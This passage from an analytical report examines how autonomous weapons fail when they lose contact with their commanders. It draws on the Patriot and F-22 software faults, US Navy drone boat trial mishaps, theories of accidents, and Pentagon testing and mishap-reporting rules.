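The rounding error doesn't fully explain the failure. Skeel (1992) points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel learned that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, but had not put it in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. This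 partial improvement made the tracking worse, because the computer now subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

By the time of the attack, the Army knew about the clock error and had corrected software on the way, but it didn't expect anyone to run a Patriot for that long. The designers meant a Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it stood for days guarding airfields and ports. Iraq fired the Scud but did not cause the clock error. Anyone who knew the trigger could have reproduced the fault by leaving a Patriot on for a day, and could have cleared it by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. An uncrewed boat on a three-week patrol could have a similar fault, with nobody on board to restart it and perhaps no link for sending a restart command.

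The trigger can also be a place. On February 10, 2007, a dozen F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. According to The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007), their navigation computers all crashed at once at the international date line, as the jets' longitude changed from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. The pilots couldn't restart the computers and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

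Accounts differ on how bad the failure was. Scharre writes that eight jets lost all their computers, citing a retired general's remarks on CNN. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* quotes those remarks, in which the general said the jets lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. According to Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, navigation failed on six of the twelve jets, which is probably the better figure. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force confirmed only a software problem in the navigation system. The date-line explanation therefore comes from press reports and the retired general, whose accounts agree.

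The exact coding error is not public. Time reported that nothing in the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code covered crossing the date line. Such a gap could make a program miscalculate how far the jet has moved. A jet that flies from 179.9 degrees west to 179.9 degrees east has moved 0.2 degrees, but a program that stores western longitudes as negative numbers and simply subtracts will calculate a move of 359.8 degrees.

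*Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) reports that the squadron had recently deployed to Alaska. Flights between Virginia and Alaska could not have revealed a fault triggered by crossing the date line. *Raptor glitches being fixed* (The Honolulu Advertiser, 2007) reports that engineers found the problem within hours once the jets had crossed it. They had a fix in about two days. An uncrewed weapon with the same fault would have had no pilot to notice it and follow a tanker home.

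A failure rate measured in tests is an average over the conditions in those tests. Suppose a weapon always fails in one condition, and that condition arises on one test flight in 10,000. The measured rate is 0.01 percent. If the force sends the weapon, with the same software, to a region where the condition arises on every flight, the rate becomes 100 percent.

A fault that testers have seen is much less dangerous than one they haven't, even if both are equally common. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. Soldiers would know to watch for this mistake if it had happened in tests, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

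### The same fault in every weapon

A commander with 500 weapons also has to ask whether they will fail one at a time or together. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a mission. If the faults are independent, like worn bearings, about five will fail. If the 1 percent is the chance that the mission sets off a fault in software they all share, there is a 99 percent chance that none will fail and a 1 percent chance that all 500 will.

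| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.7 percent | 99 percent |
| Chance of 20 or more failures | Less than one in a million | 1 percent |
| Chance that all 500 fail | Effectively zero | 1 percent |

A commander might contain five stray weapons, but 500 could destroy much of the commander's own force or start a wider war. A planner who looks only at averages would treat the two forces as equally safe, because their averages are the same.

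The shared fault is also harder to notice in advance. Independent faults almost certainly cause a few failures in the first large mission, so engineers can start work on them, whereas a shared fault leaves a 99 percent chance that the mission goes perfectly. If the 500 successful flights all took place on the same day in the same conditions, they amount to roughly one trial of the shared software, not 500, and the 3/*n* rule is almost useless for a single trial.

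Real forces have both independent and shared faults. Suppose that nine tenths of the 1 percent risk comes from independent faults and one tenth from a shared one. The average is still about five failures, and most missions will look as if all the faults were independent. But there is a one in 1,000 chance that every weapon fails, and nearly all of that chance comes from the shared fault.

Common-mode failures can have causes other than software. When an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, its backup generators started as planned. Scharre writes that the waves that followed were more than 40 feet high, went over the plant's 30-foot walls and flooded 12 of its 13 generators. Because the generators stood on the same low ground, their chances of failing were not independent. If they had been, and each generator had had a 1 percent chance of failing,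 the chance of losing a given 12 would have been one in a trillion trillion.

A group of weapons can also stop together without attacking anything. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post about the defence company Anduril, describes a US Navy exercise in May 2025 in which 30 drone boats running its autonomy software rejected their inputs and went idle. Crews spent the night towing the boats to shore because they endangered other vessels. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely. The post is second-hand and doesn't identify the fault. If the boats were following a shared fallback, it probably prevented something worse, but it also disabled them all at once.

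One repair can fix every weapon that shares the same software, but it comes too late for a weapon already out of contact. The Air Force, for example, applied its F-22 fix to all 87 aircraft in the fleet.

### An enemy who looks for the fault

An enemy can search for conditions that make a weapon fail, rather than leave them to chance. Suppose a weapon fails in one condition out of 1,000, where a condition is a particular combination of target, light, weather and radio signals. A force that flies 100 missions in random conditions has about a 10 percent chance of meeting at least one that causes a failure. An enemy who tries 5,000 independent conditions has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance that none of them causes a failure is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.007.

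The defender's testers can make the same search, but it helps them less. If 1,000 of a million possible conditions cause failure, testers who try 5,000 at random will find about five bad ones and fix them. An enemy who then tries 5,000 at random still has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one of the roughly 995 left. The testers would do much better if many of the bad conditions had the same cause, since one repair might then remove hundreds. This is a good reason to look for the cause of each failure instead of just correcting the case that revealed it.

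The enemy's search is usually less efficient than this. Five thousand photographs of one truck in slightly different light cover fewer than 5,000 independent conditions. An enemy working on the battlefield may also be unable to tell whether a trick worked. If they recognise only one success in ten, the chance of knowingly finding a bad condition in 5,000 tries drops to 39 percent. Testing on captured software largely removes the difficulty of recognising success.

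How soon an enemy can first force an error depends on how fast it can search for a condition that causes one. If the condition occurs once in 1,000 tries, an enemy making 100 tries a week in the field would need ten weeks on average to find it. With captured software and 5,000 tries a day, the average falls to about five hours. Even a commander who knew everything about the weapon would have to guess which method the enemy was using.

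A failure rate measured in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to forced errors, because an enemy who has found a condition that makes the weapon fail can create it at will. Some attacks never occur in peacetime. If nobody spoofed the weapon during 10,000 training flights, those flights did not test it against spoofing, and the bound of 3/10,000 applies only to the other risks.

If a weapon goes 200 days in wartime without a forced error, it may be hard to trick, or the enemy may be saving the trick for a more valuable occasion. When engineers fix a fault, the enemy looks for another, so the rate of forced errors after the repair may not resemble the rate before it. Mishaps can sensibly be estimated as a rate per flight, but for forced errors it is more useful to estimate what the enemy knows, how fast they can test ideas and what they would gain from success.

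Opposing weapons can also set each other off without anyone planning it. Scharre points out that competitors don't show each other their algorithms, so neither side can test how its system will behave against the other's. Automated trading programs interacted this way in the 2010 stock market crash. Exchanges now halt trading in a share when its price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Nobody can halt a battle like that, and if both sides' weapons are out of contact, neither side's commanders can stop their own weapons.

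### Missing records

A lost link also removes evidence that people would use to predict the next failure. Suppose a drone loses contact at 14:03 and hits the wrong building at 14:31. Its target recogniser may have failed a second before the strike, or its estimate of its own position may have been wrong since 14:05. The fault may also have started before the link failed. If the explosion destroyed the drone's memory, the operator has only the last report received and the time of impact.

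Not knowing when failures occur during an outage makes it hard to predict how well a precaution will work. If, for example, about 6 percent of drones fail during 30-minute outages, the risk could be a steady 0.2 percent for every minute out of contact, or it could be zero for the first 20 minutes and then 0.6 percent a minute as some error builds up. A force that knows only how each flight ended can't tell which, because both produce about the same total. Limiting outages to 15 minutes would reduce failures to about 3 percent in the first case and eliminate them in the second.

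The Patriot's clock error was the kind that builds up over time, and a data recorder revealed it. According to GAO, the Patriot had no built-in recorder. American commanders had portable ones but chose not to use them because they feared a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on February 11, 1991, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

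A recorder in an uncrewed weapon helps only if someone recovers it. The weapons that return are mostly the ones that worked, while some of those that failed are at the bottom of a lake or have been captured by the enemy. A force that studies only the recordings it has will probably think its weapons are more reliable than they are.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Some researchers believe that no amount of testing or record-keeping can prevent every serious accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. A system is complex in Perrow's sense if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

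Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and made it shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps came on, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All of this happened in 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve. Each fault was minor, and Perrow thought the essence of the accident was "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

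Testers can't try every possible interaction between components because there are too many. A weapon with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing one group of three every minute, day and night, would take about 112 days and would cover only one order of failure in one kind of weather.

Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them. Failures that spread quickly call for central authority, but failures that nobody understands call for decisions by people on the spot who know the system (as summarised in Ding 2024, *Machine Failing*). A weapon out of contact has neither, because its commander can't reach it and the only thing making decisions on the spot is the software that may be failing.

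The theory is better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. It implies that accidents will occur if a system runs for long enough, but gives no estimate of how long that is. This also makes the theory hard to disprove, because a system that has had no accidents may not have run for long enough.

Other researchers reply that some organisations run dangerous and complicated technology for years with very few accidents. Their standard examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. They attribute this record to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most about a problem, studying small failures and letting authority move between headquarters and the people on the spot. Some scholars have proposed these high-reliability organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

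The model applies better to preparing a weapon than to its flight. A careful force can restart computers on schedule, investigate near misses and refuse to launch a weapon that has behaved oddly. But once the link is lost, no experienced operator can notice that something looks wrong and break a rule to prevent an accident. Ding adds that many of the military operations these researchers studied, such as non-combat flying, protected safety from competing priorities. In a war, a force may decide to launch a weapon even though it has behaved oddly.

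Ding, a political scientist, thinks both sides focus too much on what happens after a military has fielded a system. In his view, the decisions that matter often come years earlier, when contractors design the software with little advice from the people who will use it. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, a contractor finishes the requirements, then the design, then the code. Users try the product only near the end, when changing the design to fix any serious problems they find is slow and expensive.

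One of Ding's cases is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator that would show this, but he lost. Jaffe told Ding that his managers had some valid objections, including a lack of space on the display and the risk of giving operators too much information.

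Ding doesn't claim that design explains everything. The Vincennes crew may also have been confused because the system gave the airliner's track number to another aircraft, which looks more like one of Perrow's unexpected interactions. Ding also grants that such an interaction fits one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the bridge crew was exhausted and poorly trained, as the high-reliability school would expect. But the Navy had also installed touch-screen steering without consulting its own specialists on how people use machines.

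Dhahran is Ding's clearest example of a fault that specialists knew about but had not yet fixed in the field. He argues that it was not a normal accident, because engineers understood the cause and had written a correction. They did not give it priority, he says, because they didn't believe anyone would run a Patriot for so long. GAO's chronology supports part of this. The Army released corrected software on February 16, five days after receiving the Israeli data. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, although the Israeli figures implied a limit of about 20 hours. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

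The Army wrote the correction quickly, and officials blamed the delay in delivering it on wartime transport. The vague warning was the worse mistake. An instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have required no new software and no aircraft to deliver it. It would probably have let the battery track the Scud, though Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

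This weakens Ding's further claim that a better organisation could not have prevented the failure. The Israeli commanders had the same American-made system, and they found the error because they recorded its performance. Perrow's theory also helps explain the failure, since old and new code interacted in a way the programmers hadn't noticed. But there was only one fault, it had a simple trigger, and the deaths were avoidable once people knew about it.

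The F-22 fault supports Perrow's argument even less. The International Date Line is well known, and the failure didn't require a chain of coincidences. Someone with experience of Pacific flights might have spotted the flaw during design, and Ding wants contractors to get that kind of advice earlier.

Ding's evidence for his solution is weaker than his evidence for the problem. It comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the Air Force planned flights with software that its own programmers had developed with constant feedback from users. The software began to fail under the load, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that a mistake would have had milder consequences than in his other cases. The programmers could also talk to the users throughout, which is impossible with a weapon that has lost contact.

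People can also know about a fault without knowing when it will cause harm. After an accident, investigators can often find someone who gave a warning, but they rarely count the warnings that no accident followed. Suppose a weapon has 200 known faults, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident that year is 18 percent. If one happens, its cause will look obvious afterwards, but nobody could have said beforehand which fault it would be. Ding partly addresses this problem of hindsight in the Vincennes case by using a government review of Aegis testing that drew on interviews from before the shootdown.

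The three theories complement one another more than their supporters suggest. Perrow's theory best explains failures that no one could reasonably have foreseen, and it gives a commander reason to limit what a weapon can do if it fails. Ding's theory covers faults that someone already knows about. A commander can ask to see these faults and their triggers before launch. High-reliability research helps explain why one force finds and acts on such faults sooner than another.

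All three are theories of accidents, however, and leave out an enemy who wants the failure to happen. Scharre notes that everyone running a nuclear plant is trying to keep it safe, whereas military systems exist because of an adversary. Known faults are therefore more urgent than an accident rate would suggest. A fault that chance would trigger once in ten years may be the first one an enemy uses, if they get the contractor's fault list before the weapons are repaired.

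## Testing a weapon for failure out of contact

Testers can find some of a weapon's faults before an enemy does by deliberately cutting the link to its commander, in conditions they choose, and recording how the weapon behaves. The US Department of Defense has two main sets of rules for this work. Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 covers testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them, and still applies when the senior reviews are waived. The department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually cited as Manual 5000.101, has more detailed procedures for systems that are autonomous or use AI.

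The manual focuses on networks trained on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The Department of Defense (2025) also has a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, meaning tests that engineers run while they can still change the design.

Neither the directive's testing rules nor the manual contains an instruction to cut the weapon's link to its commander during tests. But the directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and jamming is the most obvious countermeasure to a weapon with a radio.

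### Listing the states

Testers start by listing the weapon's operating states, such as flying out, searching, tracking a selected target, attacking and returning, and the moves the design allows between them. A weapon with eight states has 56 possible moves from one state to another. If the design allows 15 of them, testers should check that those 15 work with and without a link, then try to trigger the other 41.

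A US Navy trial in 2025 shows why the forbidden moves need testing. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes an account of the trial, in which the drone boats' autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. On one boat, it somehow came on during towing. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but the boat was tied to the towboat. The drone boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. The captain had no way of taking control of the drone boat.

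In the manual, the Department of Defense defines negative testing as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs. In the directive, it also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody programmed but which arises when parts of a system interact. The 80-metre rule and the tow rope are a simple example, since each was harmless without the other.

### Choosing which conditions to combine

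Testers then choose the conditions to vary. Five conditions with four levels each might look like this:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| What fails | Orders; reports; both; both, in short pulses |
| When it fails | Flying out; searching; just after the operator selects a target; final approach |
| Satellite navigation | Good; absent; wrong by 100 metres; wrong by 3 kilometres |
| View | Clear; low sun; fog; smoke |
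| Near the target | Nothing; civilian vehicle; friendly vehicle; decoy |

Five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations. Few programmes could fly them all, so testers look for a small set of flights that still covers a lot. The five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair can be set in 16 ways, which makes 160 paired settings. Each flight sets all five conditions, so it covers 10 paired settings. Sixteen well-chosen flights can cover all 160 exactly once. Sixteen flights chosen at random would have only about a 64 percent chance of including any given paired setting.

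The sixteen flights would reveal a fault that always occurs in fog when the weapon's satellite position is wrong by 100 metres. They are much worse at finding faults that need three conditions at once. For example, a weapon might attack a friendly vehicle only if the link fails just after target selection, the position is wrong by 100 metres and a friendly vehicle is nearby. The flights cover 160 of the 640 three-way combinations, or a quarter.

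| Flights | Pairs covered | Three-way combinations covered | All five conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 of 160 | 160 of 640 | 16 of 1,024 |
| 64 | 160 of 160 | 640 of 640 | 64 of 1,024 |
| 1,024 | 160 of 160 | 640 of 640 | 1,024 of 1,024 |

Sixty-four flights are worth making if testers choose them carefully. But covering a combination means testing it only once, so a fault that appears half the time under that combination has an even chance of being missed. If testers repeat each of the sixteen tests 20 times, they make 320 flights, but only 20 for each pair of levels. Even if none of those 20 flights fails, the failure rate for that pair could still be as high as about 15 percent under the 3/*n* rule.

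The Department of Defense lists combinatorial testing in the manual as one method testers can use, but doesn't specify how many conditions they must combine. No number would be enough for every system. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. A reviewer should at least know which combinations the testers left out.

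### Cutting the link at the right moments

If testers cut the link at random, they will usually cut it when little is happening. Suppose the software takes half a second to pass the operator's chosen target to the onboard tracker, and a link failure during that half-second leaves the weapon free to choose its own target. On a 20-minute flight, a random cut has a 1 in 2,400 chance of landing in that half-second, and 300 random cuts have only a 12 percent chance of finding the fault. A tester who has listed the software's 15 allowed moves from one state to another can cut the link just before, during and just after each one, which takes 45 flights. The test equipment has to trigger the cut automatically, because nobody can time it to half a second by hand.

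Tests should also vary the length of the outage, and on some flights the link should never come back. In October 2026 the US Navy sent an uncrewed boat to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens to such boats if the ship controlling them is lost. The boats could all lose contact at once, and any boat whose fallback is to return to that ship would have nowhere to go.

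Testers still need a way to stop a weapon that goes out of control. They can use a separate radio that connects only to the engine cut-off or the fuze, because a weapon whose own software can receive the stop signal isn't fully out of contact. They should also work out what the weapon would have done if they hadn't stopped it, and count the test as a failure if it was already carrying out a wrong attack. Otherwise the results describe a weapon with a safety crew, which it won't have in use.

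### Bad sensors and an enemy who adapts

Testers should also degrade satellite navigation, before cutting the link on some flights and after cutting it on others. An operator may be able to correct a weapon that loses satellite signals while the link still works, but not one that loses them afterwards. The sixteen flights don't test for this because they set levels, not the order of events.

False positions that are only slightly wrong, or that drift slowly from the true position, are the most useful to test because the weapon's checks may miss them. Testers can feed false signals into the receiver by cable to avoid misleading aircraft nearby, though this leaves the antenna untested.

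For target recognition, the Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the training data and must include some that are unlike the training data. Developers can see the ordinary test dataset, so a high score on it is weaker evidence. The department also wants evaluators to consider how compressing a network to fit another computer affects its performance. A recogniser that did well on a laboratory machine may do worse on the small computer inside a drone.

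A team playing the enemy should then choose its own conditions, because following a script tests the weapon against an enemy who never learns. The Department of Defense asks for adaptive adversaries in the directive, and in the manual it requires survivability tests to include tampering with data, deceiving the recogniser and extracting information from it.

A sensible test has the team attack first using only what it learned from watching several flights, then again with a captured weapon. Comparing the two results shows how much the weapon's protection depends on secrecy. If the team needs six weeks to force an error from observation alone but two days with the software, a commander should expect the protection to weaken soon after the enemy first captures a weapon. Once engineers have fixed what the team found, the team should attack again, because the repair may have introduced a new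 weakness.

### Recording permissions and testing again

A test needs to record when the weapon has permission to attack, as well as whether it attacked the wrong thing. Suppose a weapon should give up permission to attack within 2 seconds of losing its link, but takes 9. On most flights, no target comes into view during the extra 7 seconds, so no harm results. If a target appears in that time on 1 flight in 200, there is a 74 percent chance that 60 test flights will pass without a wrong attack. A record of the permission state over time reveals the fault on the first flight.

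The record should also include the evidence the software used for each change of permission, with times from a clock independent of the weapon's own. Testers can then replay a pulsed outage and check whether permission returned only after the software had the evidence the recovery rule requires.

The Department of Defense requires new tests for any software change after a weapon's initial operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still work, and wants testers to automate them where feasible. Testers must also check for new operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, but only "as directed by" the Pentagon's operational test office, so this rule depends on that office having someone to direct them.

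Retraining a recogniser is a software change even if the training images stay the same. According to the manual, training the same kind of network twice on the same data can produce different networks. The new network may match the old one's average score but fail on different vehicles. A force that updates its drones every month can't repeat hundreds of flights after each update, but it can rerun every recorded scene and every earlier failure on a computer, then fly a smaller set of live tests.

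### What simulation adds and where it misleads

Simulation makes it practical to test all 1,024 combinations. If each combination takes a 20-minute flight and the range allows four flights a day, live testing would take 256 days. Twenty computers running simulated flights at normal speed would finish in about 17 hours. Testers can also let a simulated failure, such as an attack on an ambulance, run to the end without hurting anyone. The Department of Defense requires test plans to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and a mix of live and simulated elements to explore how systems fail.

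A simulation contains only the causes of failure that somebody put into it. If programmers model jamming as a clean switch from a good link to none, no simulated flight will show what the weapon does when an enemy pulses the jammer. After 100,000 successful runs, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.003 percent on the failure rate, but that bound applies only to the simulated weapon in simulated conditions. Results can change outdoors, as they did with the patterns for hiding cars.

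The department wants checks on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings. One good check is to record the simulation's predictions for sixteen live flights before the flights take place. If it predicts that permission will always lapse within 2 seconds, but on three flights the lapse takes 9 seconds, the testers can't rely on the 1,024 simulated results until they know why.

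The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with performance in the field. It also recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because their failure puts human lives at risk in a different way from the failure of a crewed aircraft. Adapted rules could make it easier to fly the risky tests that simulation can't replace.

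### Trials that went wrong in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a towboat had capsized in a separate test with another BlackSea boat. The towboat's captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

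A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. Those two parts of the control system can stop communicating while the people in charge still have a good radio connection, so the reported causes don't establish that anyone lost contact with either boat.

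The collision is still relevant to lost-link tests, because many designers would make stopping a boat's fallback. Testing one boat at a time would show that it stops safely, but not whether the boat behind it would detect that it had stopped.

The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the incidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

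The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) brought to public attention a May 2025 exercise in which 30 drone boats went idle. The boats rejected their inputs, which suggests that commands were reaching them. According to Law in Action, Navy personnel wrote in a routine follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. If that is right, the people running the exercise had a poor idea of what the boats would do, which would matter even more if the boats were out of contact.

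Aircraft have failed in trials too. Reuters reported that two Altius drones, made by Anduril, failed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, and described a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and how some of its drones performed. It is unclear whether either drone had lost contact. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat jet, crashed. David Alexander, who heads its maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. His explanation suggests a fault on board rather than in the data link.

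These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the number of trials that went well isn't public. Failures in trials are also partly a good sign, since trials are meant to find faults. Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that BlackSea's boat type, one of which was in the collision, had taken part in its first live-fire training exercise with the Navy by July 2026. Whether that was too soon depends on what the Navy changed and retested in the intervening year, and a limited search found no public explanation of this from the Navy.

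### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's independent test office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, wrote Manual 5000.101. Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

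Some posts have since returned. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 45 posts in January 2026, though it may omit some, since its figures for May 2025 add up to only 89. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because programmes were cancelled or merged. The office had about two programmes for each authorised post before the cuts and now has nearly four.

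Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. One of the gaps Breaking Defense mentions is electronic warfare, the expertise needed for a jamming test. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

The office's oversight is most limited for the new weapons being bought fastest. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) notes that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes. The directive's testing rules apply to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons among the other 95 or so, but this office isn't checking whether the services comply.

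Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that wasn't required by law and slowed the delivery of good weapons, and he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but said they risked the loss of independent oversight. Speed has a safety benefit for weapons that may lose contact, because enemy jamming changes quickly and a weapon that spends two years in testing may have passed against jammers that are no longer used.

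The case against the cuts is that fielding a weapon early doesn't replace testing it, because a force learns less from a failure in the field than from one on a range, where it can recover the records. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). GAO's warning about weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls comes from the testing office's own staff, who have an interest in defending the office. A count of the faults they missed would be better evidence, but it isn't possible because those faults went undocumented.

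Independent tests don't have to be slow. In a separate review from December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with good practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and using digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep matched to the real system. The policies for the routes that take most of the spending largely lacked these practices. By August 2026 the department had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to Warren's office. Cutting the testers without changing the methods probably loses oversight and gains less speed than the department could have had.

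Outsiders can also see less than before, because in 2026 the Pentagon withdrew the test office's annual reports from public view. An official justified this by saying that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but these were already unclassified versions, and the watchdog group POGO has put copies online, so the removal mostly affects people who don't know where to find them.

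### What a reviewer should ask for

Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, the Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to verify that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, to a standard that fits the possible consequences. Its directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but gives no figures for them. A reviewer therefore has to ask the programme's managers what failure rate they consider acceptable, and should get the answer before seeing the test results.

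| Evidence to demand | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|
| All operating states and moves between them | Nobody tried the forbidden moves |
| The combinations tested and those left out | A pass rate without a list of conditions |
| Flights with the link cut around each move | Cuts only in steady flight |
| Permission states over time | A record of hits and misses only |
| The enemy team's findings, time and access | A fixed script, or no new attempt after repairs |
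| Simulation predictions beside live results | Predictions written after the flights |
| The software version tested | A different version on the weapon |

A weapon should be permitted to operate out of contact only in conditions that its tests covered. If the longest outage tested was 30 minutes, over open sea, the reviewer has no basis for approving two hours over a town. The weapon's own timer and boundary can enforce such limits, provided that they were also tested.

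Even a weapon that meets every requirement in the table may have faults that appear only in combinations of conditions that no test flight covered. If a team playing the enemy tries for six weeks and can't make the weapon fail, another team, or the same team with more time, might still succeed. Testing also can't establish that an order will remain right after launch.

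## Deciding whether an incident was a mishap or a forced error

After a wrong attack, investigators have to find out whether an enemy caused it and whether the weapon had a design defect. Both can be true, so evidence of one, such as a jammer or a software fault, doesn't rule out the other.

### The official rules

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019), usually cited as Instruction 6055.07, sets the US military's rules for such inquiries. It defines a mishap as "an unplanned event or series of events" that causes damage, injury or illness. Its flowchart classifies an event as a mishap if it caused death, injury, illness or property damage and that outcome was not intended.

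Neither question mentions an enemy. Enemy action is first considered in the next step, a list of 21 exemptions. The second exempts damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", including damage from manoeuvring under fire, but "not including suspected cases of friendly fire". The seventeenth exempts sabotage, terrorism and crime. Once an exemption applies, the instruction requires nothing more. Under these rules, a drone that an enemy shoots down has therefore had a mishap, but nobody has to investigate it. This definition of "mishap" is wider than one that excludes enemy action.

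The Marine Corps excludes enemy action earlier. The *mishap reporting guidelines* of MCAS Cherry Point, an air station in North Carolina, list "Combat/Hostile loss" among the events that are not mishaps. Under the Marine Corps' *Aviation Mishap Classification and Reporting Requirements*, aviators must still send an initial notification after direct enemy action, so at least a first record exists.

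The word "direct" is hard to apply to weapons that an enemy can trick. A missile hitting a drone is clearly direct action. An enemy transmitter that shifts the drone's position estimate, causing it to fly into a hill, is less clearly so. The exemption doesn't mention jamming or spoofing.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) makes the exemptions harder to use as a shortcut, because commanders must open an investigation to determine whether one applies. But it also adds an exemption under which the loss of a drone is not a reportable mishap if a commander with the right authority knowingly accepted the risk because the mission justified it. The safety office then emails a short account to the Air Force's chief of safety. A force could lose twenty drones to the same enemy trick and record each loss only in an email, without an inquiry. The exemption covers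 damage to the drone, but not to whatever the drone hits.

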